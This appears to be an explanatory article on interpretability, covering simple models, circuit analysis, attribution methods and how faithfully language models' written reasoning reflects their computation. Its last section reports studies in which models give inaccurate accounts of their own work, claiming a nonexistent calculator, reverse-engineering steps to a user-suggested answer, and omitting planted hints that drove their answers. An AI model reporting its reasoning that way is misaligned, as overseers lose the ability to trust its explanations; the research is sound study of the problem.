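What a decision tree's poor performance means depends on how the tree was trained. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, discusses CART, a method for training trees that dates from 1984 and is still in use. CART chooses and prunes questions by rules of thumb and doesn't optimise any overall objective, so a poor result might mean that no good tree exists or that CART failed to find one. Newer methods can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes, and some can list every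 good small tree for a dataset.

Neural networks are the hardest models to follow. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the methods for training them were powerful, but that nobody understood how those methods worked or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep (many-layered) networks. He accepts the claim for algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with thousands of input variables is not simulatable, and one that relies on heavily engineered variables is not decomposable. In one of his own medical studies, linear models came close to a neural network's accuracy only with heavily engineered variables, while the network could use nearly raw measurements.

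His argument refutes the general claim, but it gives networks only a small advantage. Decomposability also covers parameters and calculations, and meaningful input measurements don't explain the thousands of weights that process them. The argument also doesn't count against a linear model with ten plain input variables.

### Rudin's case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, engineers should build models that people can follow from the start, instead of training a black box and explaining it afterwards. She doesn't think interpretability can have an all-purpose definition. It usually means limiting the model's form to suit the field, for example by allowing only a few input variables or requiring risk to rise with age.

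One of her examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three priors.

The rule list predicts no arrest when none of its rules apply. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules in under a minute and proved that no other rule list balanced errors and length better. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors and that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. Rudin reports that such mistakes have sometimes decided whether someone got bail.

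The comparison with COMPAS is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin believes it would count as interpretable if the company published it. Her work on New York's power grid is more relevant to complexity. When her team tried to predict which parts of the grid would fail, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained much more by showing simple models to the power engineers, who spotted errors in the data.

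Cases like these lead Rudin to propose that nobody deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the rule would make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies can earn more from a secret model. She also argues that a well-designed credit score should improve only when someone becomes a better borrower, so people couldn't game it even if it were transparent. That is a good aim, but the scores described earlier didn't meet it.

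### Many equally good models

Rudin also has a mathematical reason to expect simple models to often be accurate enough. For many datasets, very different models fit about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film. The Rashomon set is all the models whose loss is close to the lowest achievable.

The argument starts with noise, meaning that the input variables don't fully determine the outcome. Two pneumonia patients may have identical records, yet one dies and the other survives, so no model can predict both outcomes correctly from those records. Noise also makes it harder to tell good models apart. A test on 1,000 patients will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points if a model's true error rate is 30%, but by only 0.3 if it is 1%.

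Complicated models tend to do worse on new cases when the data is noisy, which pushes analysts towards simpler types of model. A larger share of these simpler models then look about equally good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) studies this link between noise and simplicity.

The last step is to see why a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simpler model. Suppose one of the good models is a curve with many bends. A large set probably includes every curve within some distance of that one, and at least one of those is likely to be smoother. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which mathematicians can prove that a simpler model exists before anyone has found it.

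This makes it reasonable to look for a simple model whenever the data are noisy, but it doesn't guarantee one that a nurse could use. A curve with eight bends is simpler than one with twenty but still hard to follow. The Rashomon effect also limits what people can learn from a simple model. Rudin points out that an input variable may matter a lot in one good model and not at all in another. So the three rules for predicting arrests fully explain how that model works, but another list with different rules might predict arrests just as well.

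Rudin repeated the case in an August 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. She said that data on loans, criminal risk and many health problems are too noisy to support complicated models. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, or where a person can check the output, as when a program outlines organs on a scan and a person corrects the outlines.

One objection is that nobody has such a simple model for language or for most work with images, and Rudin largely agrees. In her 2025 paper, she described vision and language as non-noisy problems, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and said that enormously complex networks dominate both. She thinks image models can be partly interpretable. According to Duke Magazine, her team is developing a system that diagnoses breast cancer by comparing a scan with others, and shows those other scans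 to the radiologist. But in the interview she said that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, or even what interpretability would mean for them.

Lipton warned in 2016 that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match people at complex tasks. Rudin's proposed rule avoids this because it bans a black box only when there is an equally accurate interpretable alternative. Language models currently have no such alternative, so the rule would not restrict them.

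### Features, circuits and interventions

If no simple model performs a task well enough, people can try to work out how a complicated one does it. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to recover the algorithm that a trained network runs.

Researchers look for features, which are patterns inside the network that seem to stand for something. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 study of an image network in which early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Sometimes a feature is the activity of one unit, or neuron. But a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features spread over many neurons. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection.

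A circuit is a group of features, together with the connections between them, that carries out part of a task. For example, several edge detectors might feed into a curve detector. Such an explanation can seem convincing but be wrong, because a feature may be active without affecting the output. Researchers therefore test the explanation by setting part of the network's activity to zero, or replacing it with activity from another input, and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

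### A network that adds on a clock face

The classic example is a small network that learned modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network used in today's language models, with 512 neurons and a little over 200,000 parameters.

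The network first memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. Much later in training, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it had learned for adding two numbers, a and b:

1. It places each number on a circle, giving a the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b the coordinates cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are.
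2. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using the school formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a matching one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

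With only one frequency, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. For k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. Adding the other four frequencies widens the gap. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the wrong one about 1.4.

The evidence for this account is strong. The cosine formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any of the five frequencies made performance much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 neurons with the formulas they had derived, and accuracy didn't change.

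They could also follow the learning as it happened. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data. The test loss stayed flat during that time and fell only afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised. Looking inside the network therefore revealed thousands of passes of progress that didn't show up in the test loss.

### What later work revised

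In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a clock with 59 numbers and found that small changes to the design could produce a different method of solving the same problem. They called the method described above the Clock and the other one the Pizza.

A Pizza network finds the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies towards 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 6, because 18 is equivalent to 6 on the clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum by recognising the line. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums differ. The network compensates by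 using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A Pizza network got 32.8% of its answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

The original account was also incomplete, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the main layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that in Pizza networks, each neuron in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. The sum of these areas approximates an integral whose value is the cosine the network needs.

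In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more general method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly equivalent numbers, and the right answer is the number all the sets share. Whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza then depends on how much detail the description includes.

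In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain where the frequencies come from by studying a simpler network on a clock with 23 numbers. They proved that frequencies compete inside each neuron during training, and that which one wins depends on the neuron's random starting weights. Individual neurons give noisy answers, but the errors cancel out when the network adds their answers together. For this one small network, these results supply much of the algorithmic transparency that Lipton found missing in deep learning.

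The 2023 account therefore holds for some networks that learn the task, but not all. *The Clock and the Pizza* includes a measure on which a Clock network scored 0.85 and a Pizza network scored 0.17. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies this measure to networks trained with several learning rules, and all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well on the Clock side.

Several teams needed more than three years to get this far with a network whose task can be written in one line of algebra. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis needed a lot of manual work and that larger models would need automated methods. They also had the advantage of already knowing exactly what the network was supposed to compute, which nobody knows for a language model.

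### How much of a large model researchers can follow

No one has produced a comparable account of a whole language model. The AI company Anthropic introduces its interpretability research on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers have worked out parts of the computation, usually for one prompt or one narrow task at a time.

*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes one way to follow a model's steps. Researchers train a more interpretable component to imitate parts of the model, replace those parts with it, and draw a graph of the steps that lead from a particular prompt to the output. Anthropic's researchers found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph describes the modified model, which may work somewhat differently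 from the original.

Two methods from 2026 do not use the stand-in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through a model's own neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model made its verbs agree with their subjects. For questions that required going from a city to its state and then to the state capital, they found small groups of neurons for individual steps, and changing these altered the answer. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* focuses on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, and tries to explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

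Language models are harder to explain than a circuit of 100 neurons suggests. Verb agreement is a tiny part of what a language model does, and finding the neurons that control it doesn't explain everything those neurons calculate. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the smallest parts of a model that could approximate its full output. They found that the computation in a variety of models had two distinct phases, one of which was carried out by a small group of mostly early components. Their method locates the computation but doesn't explain what it means.

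These results can't be combined into a percentage of the model that people understand. A quarter of prompts, 100 neurons and a small group of components are different kinds of quantity, and none is measured as a share of the whole computation. The results can also be hard to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic says that it has learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders and circuit graphs, but that their output is still complex and not self-explanatory. A researcher who has traced a circuit may still have to work out what it means before she can explain the model's steps.

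## Explaining the results: accounts given after the fact

A researcher who can't follow a model's steps can still try to explain its results. Lipton calls such an explanation post-hoc because it comes after the model's output. It can be useful even if it doesn't reveal how the model works, and researchers can produce it without sacrificing accuracy.

Lipton thinks people are interpretable, if at all, only through the explanations they give afterward, because their brains are black boxes. A doctor can say why she ordered a scan, but she may decide by one process and explain by another. A post-hoc explanation of a model may also fail to match how the model reached its output, because the explanation usually comes from a separate calculation, which can go wrong even when the model works perfectly.

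### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, usually an image, that most affect the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented an early version for image classifiers. The network gives each class, such as "bird", a score S. For each pixel xᵢ, the method calculates the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. The map highlights the pixels with large gradients.

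The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 for each unit of a pixel's brightness up to 100, then levels off. At a brightness of 150 the gradient is zero, although blacking out the pixel would lower the score by 1. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along the way from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image. It then multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel. Here the average gradient is about 0.0067, and 150 × 0.0067 = 1, the full amount the pixel adds to the score.

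A saliency map shows which parts of an image the network is sensitive to, but not why. If the map highlights a bird's head, the network may be responding to the beak or to the contrast with the sky. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map.

### A simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output of any model by fitting a simpler model to similar cases. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

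L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model and x is the case to explain. L measures how much g's outputs differ from f's on cases near x, πₓ gives closer cases more weight, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by forbidding more than ten non-zero weights in g. LIME makes many altered copies of x, runs f on each, and fits a linear model g to the results. L is then the sum of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the altered copies z.

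The pneumonia card is small enough to do this by hand. Take the 72-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma, whom the card does not label high-risk. Removing some or all of her three conditions gives eight combinations, including the original. Let the output be 1 for "high risk" and 0 otherwise, and let each removal halve a combination's weight. The best linear imitation is then

g = 0.15 + 0.22a + 0.22b − 0.44c

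where a, b and c again stand for being over 65, low blood pressure and asthma. Asthma has the largest weight, so a LIME explanation limited to one condition would be "asthma". The imitation is rough, however. For the one combination that the card labels high-risk, g gives 0.59 instead of 1.

LIME shows which conditions push a model's output up or down among similar cases. It doesn't settle how similar those cases should be, or whether a linear model fits them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. They also note that some behaviour can't be expressed in the terms chosen for the explanation. For example, a list of important image patches can't explain why a model labels every sepia photograph "retro".

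LIME can still expose faults that a test score doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

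### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Their version, SHAP, divides an output among the input variables. It starts from a baseline, switches the variables to the patient's values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. The Shapley value of a variable is its average change over every possible order:

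φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of variables, S runs over every set of variables that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the variables in S have the patient's values.

If the baseline for the same 72-year-old is a patient with none of the three conditions, her conditions can be added in six orders. The output changes only in the two orders that put asthma last. In these, adding the second condition, whether low blood pressure or age, raises the output to 1, and adding asthma returns it to 0. Averaging each condition's effect over all six orders gives Shapley values of 1/6 for age, 1/6 for blood pressure and −1/3 for asthma. They add up to zero, the difference between her output and the baseline's.

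Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing the output meets three conditions: the shares add up correctly, a missing variable gets nothing, and a variable's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This is an advantage over LIME, whose settings are partly chosen by rules of thumb. But the three conditions don't determine the baseline. SHAP uses an average over the data, which is slow to calculate exactly. The 46 variables in the pneumonia study have about 70 trillion combinations, so software has to approximate, sometimes by assuming that the variables are independent of each other.

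Shapley values measure how much each variable contributes to the difference between this output and a typical one. They don't directly show what would happen if the patient's age or blood pressure were different.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For the 72-year-old, it is "if she didn't have asthma, the card would label her high-risk". Finding one doesn't require looking inside the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them, or get a different decision next time.

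A prediction often has more than one counterfactual. The card rates a patient who is over 65 with low blood pressure and no asthma as high-risk, but it would not if she were younger, had normal blood pressure, or had asthma. All three counterfactuals are true of the card, but the last would be bad medical advice, because a counterfactual describes how the model would respond, and the patient's actual risk may not change in the same way.

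Another approach is to show similar past cases. Lipton describes how a computer can compare a network's internal activity on a new scan with its activity on old ones and report the closest matches. Doctors reason like this when they cite case studies. A doctor using the matches still has to work out what the scans have in common, since the network may have grouped them by the shape of the tumour or by the machine that took the scan.

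### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness, which is whether it reflects what the model computes, and its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

An explanation can be faithful but not plausible, or the reverse. "Because she has asthma, the card doesn't label her high-risk" is faithful, but a doctor would find it hard to believe. "Because her symptoms are mild, the card doesn't label her high-risk" is plausible, but the card has no entry for symptoms. Engineers can make explanations plausible by training a second model to imitate ones that people have written, but nothing in that training makes the text match what the first model did. The reasoning that language models write out may also not match how they reached their answers.

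*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that pursuing plausibility for its own sake is ethically troubling. Lipton makes a similar point about people, citing reports that crediting admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

Faithfulness is harder to check than plausibility, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. One common test is to delete the words or pixels that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. But as Madsen and colleagues note, the deletion creates an input unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. As a remedy, they describe training the model on partly deleted inputs from the start.

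### Tests on randomised networks

Another way to check an explanation method is to erase what a network has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A saliency map that faithfully explains the network should change completely.

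Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which takes gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave nearly the same map as before. The Integrated Gradients map of a bird still looked like a bird after many layers had become random, but its pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so the bird's outline appears in the map whatever the network does.

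In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so a network could learn them only by memorising. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no training.

These results show that a saliency map can't be judged by its appearance, but they don't discredit saliency maps in general. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, even Guided Backpropagation passed the test.

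### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) collects similar errors from research on neural networks. Besides saliency maps, it covers probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read some property from a network's internal activity. Probes can do well on random networks. Sparse autoencoders also find apparently meaningful features in random networks, and some methods that intervene on a network's parts have produced explanations for random ones, so the problem extends to mechanistic interpretability.

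The paper's experiments show how much the comparison with random networks matters. Probes used the activity of BERT, a language model, on 1,000 sentences to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they did much better than chance in every layer. But their results were not statistically distinguishable in any layer from those on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This can happen because words such as "awful" carry sentiment before the network processes them, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers.

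The test itself is simple. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 copies do as well, p is about 0.04. Some findings pass this test, such as one from the small language model Pythia-160m, where probes for the location of places did better on the last trained layers than on random ones.

The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how they measure its errors, and then report how uncertain it is. They would also check whether a different explanation fits equally well. For example, a network might copy its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and output 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off B changes nothing, so A alone seems to produce the output, but switching off A instead would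 suggest that B alone does. Only a further experiment, such as setting each unit to 1 when the input is 0, shows that both affect the output.

Comparison with a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. An explanation that passes depends on something the network has learned, but may still describe it wrongly. Several of the remedies take little work, though, and a researcher who skips them can't rule out that the finding is a false positive, like the one in the dead salmon.

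### Disagreement between methods

Explanation methods often disagree about the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. One described two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against refusing the loan.

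Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. The methods' explanations differed more for text than for tabular data. For the 11 most important words in news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the words. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. But the correlation over individual pixels was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of copies of an input with random noise added.

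They also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

The methods may produce different attributions even when each is applied correctly. The table gives several for the 72-year-old, all correctly calculated from the same card.

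| Method and setting | Over 65 | Low blood pressure | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all eight combinations weighted equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| LIME, each removal halves the weight | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.44 |
| LIME, each removal cuts the weight to a tenth | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.83 |
| Shapley, baseline has no conditions | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Shapley, baseline has only asthma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
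| Shapley, baseline is over 65 with low blood pressure | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each row shows a slightly different comparison. Her asthma makes no difference, for example, when she is compared with another asthma patient. A user who sees only "asthma: 0" could easily conclude that the card doesn't use asthma at all.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

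### Impossibility theorems

Some of these problems have no technical fix. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable's attribution depends only on that variable's function.

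Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise her score. A lender's model gives a score of 0.3 at the baseline income of $20,000 and 0.5 at her income of $40,000. If income is the only variable, any complete attribution method assigns it the difference, 0.2. The score might rise steadily with income, or it might climb to 0.6 at $35,000 and then fall, passing through 0.5 at $40,000. The attribution is 0.2 in both cases, but an extra $1,000 would raise her score in the first and lower it in the second.

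The theorem generalises this example. A user tries to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a case, using only the attribution. Let specificity be the chance that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance that she rejects it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

and she could get a total of 1 by tossing a coin. The proof assumes that the variable is continuous, that the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about, and that the model could bend almost freely outside that range. Neural networks of reasonable size can do so. Linear models can't, and for them these methods work.

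The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so explanation methods might work better on the networks that engineers train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, with ten networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

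One recommendation is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on many altered inputs to find out. With about 20,000 runs, one could detect over 90% of cases in which a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels, without false alarms, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that change together, so this method won't answer every question.

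Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different result, about rankings of variables by their overall importance. When variables are strongly correlated, as income and debt ratio often are, two equally good models may rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same when an engineer retrains the model, and still put every variable in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They propose averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties.

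Whether that is an improvement depends on the question. A scientist who wants to know what matters in the data should welcome a tie. An applicant refused by a particular model needs an explanation of that model, even if retraining would have produced a different one. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) deals with correlated inputs differently, by attributing the output to groups of them.

### Explanations for a purpose

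Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that an explanation is good enough if it serves its purpose, even if it isn't a complete and unique account of the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. Madsen and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of post-hoc methods, accept them in drug discovery, where an explanation suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test with a physical experiment. The scientists don't have to trust the explanation, though a wrong one wastes some laboratory time.

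This is a good defence when the explanation can be checked. With the newsgroup classifier, for example, an engineer can delete "Posting" from the messages and see whether the predictions change. The defence is weaker when no check follows the explanation, as when a bank tells an applicant why it refused her.

Lipton asks anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. This applies to both situations. If the objective is to tell applicants how to get a loan, the bank can test the explanation by making the suggested change in the application and running the model again. If the objective is to help doctors catch the model's errors, researchers have to test the explanation with doctors. "Increasing trust" is a poor objective by this standard, because a plausible but false explanation can increase trust just as well as a true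 one.

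## When a language model writes out its own steps

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning is often accurate and useful, but it is output from the same network as the answer, and it can leave out or misdescribe what the network computed. Readers may still assume that it explains how the model reached its answer.

### How a model produces its reasoning

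A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes all the text so far through its layers, which give a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces between the question and the answer.

Models learn to write out their steps in two stages. They first learn to predict human writing, which includes many worked solutions. Developers of "reasoning models" then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of text that scored well more likely. If the grader checks only the final answer, it rewards any written steps that lead to the right answer, whether or not they describe what happened inside the network.

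Writing out steps helps because a network can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token. A model that can't multiply 47 by 36 in one pass can write "47 × 30 = 1,410" and "47 × 6 = 282", then add them to get 1,692. By the time it writes the total, both intermediate numbers are in the text it takes as input, so they are part of the calculation. But the text doesn't show how the network arrived at 1,410, or why it split 36 into 30 and 6. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes.

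### Adding 36 and 59

A model's description of its steps can also be wrong. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95 straight away, without written working. The graph of its computation showed two paths running in parallel:

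- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path found the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5.

The estimate of 92 is slightly off, but the closest number to it that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

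The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school. When the researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

The model's account is partly right. The network does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a last digit of 5, but the carrying the model describes doesn't match what the network does. In Miller's terms, the school method justifies the answer but doesn't cause it. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process, the adjustment of its weights.

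The graphs describe an imitation of the model, so the researchers also tested the last-digit feature in the model itself. The feature was also active when the model had to predict the publication year, 1995, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

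### Reasoning towards a suggested answer

The model described its addition only after giving the answer. Reasoning that comes before an answer could be more faithful, because the answer can depend on it. Lindsey and colleagues found that such reasoning is sometimes faithful. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched the graph, which showed the model working from the square root of 64.

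A similar problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model's last step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it needed a cosine of 0.8 to reach 4, and it wrote 0.8. The written steps derived the answer from the cosine, but inside the network the suggested answer had determined the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to reach the new one. The square root stayed the same whatever the user suggested.

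An explanation that comes after the answer can be faithful too. The researchers described to the model a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances" and then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about a loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

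All of these are hand-picked cases in which the method worked, so they can't show how often written reasoning is faithful.

### Planted hints

To measure that on many questions, researchers need to know at least one true cause of each answer. They can arrange this by planting one. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then give it the same question with a hint added, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D", an example from Chua and Evans (2025), in *Inference-Time-Compute*. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The score is

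mention rate = (switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

That is the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the best-known version of the experiment, from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The rate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was 39%. The researchers used six kinds of hint on questions from two standard tests, one covering many academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Some hints gave a user's opinion for the model to agree with, while others hid the answer in data attached to the question or in code for grading it. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

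In March 2026, Young's *Lie to Me* repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, giving 41,832 answers. The hints changed 10,276 of them. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did.

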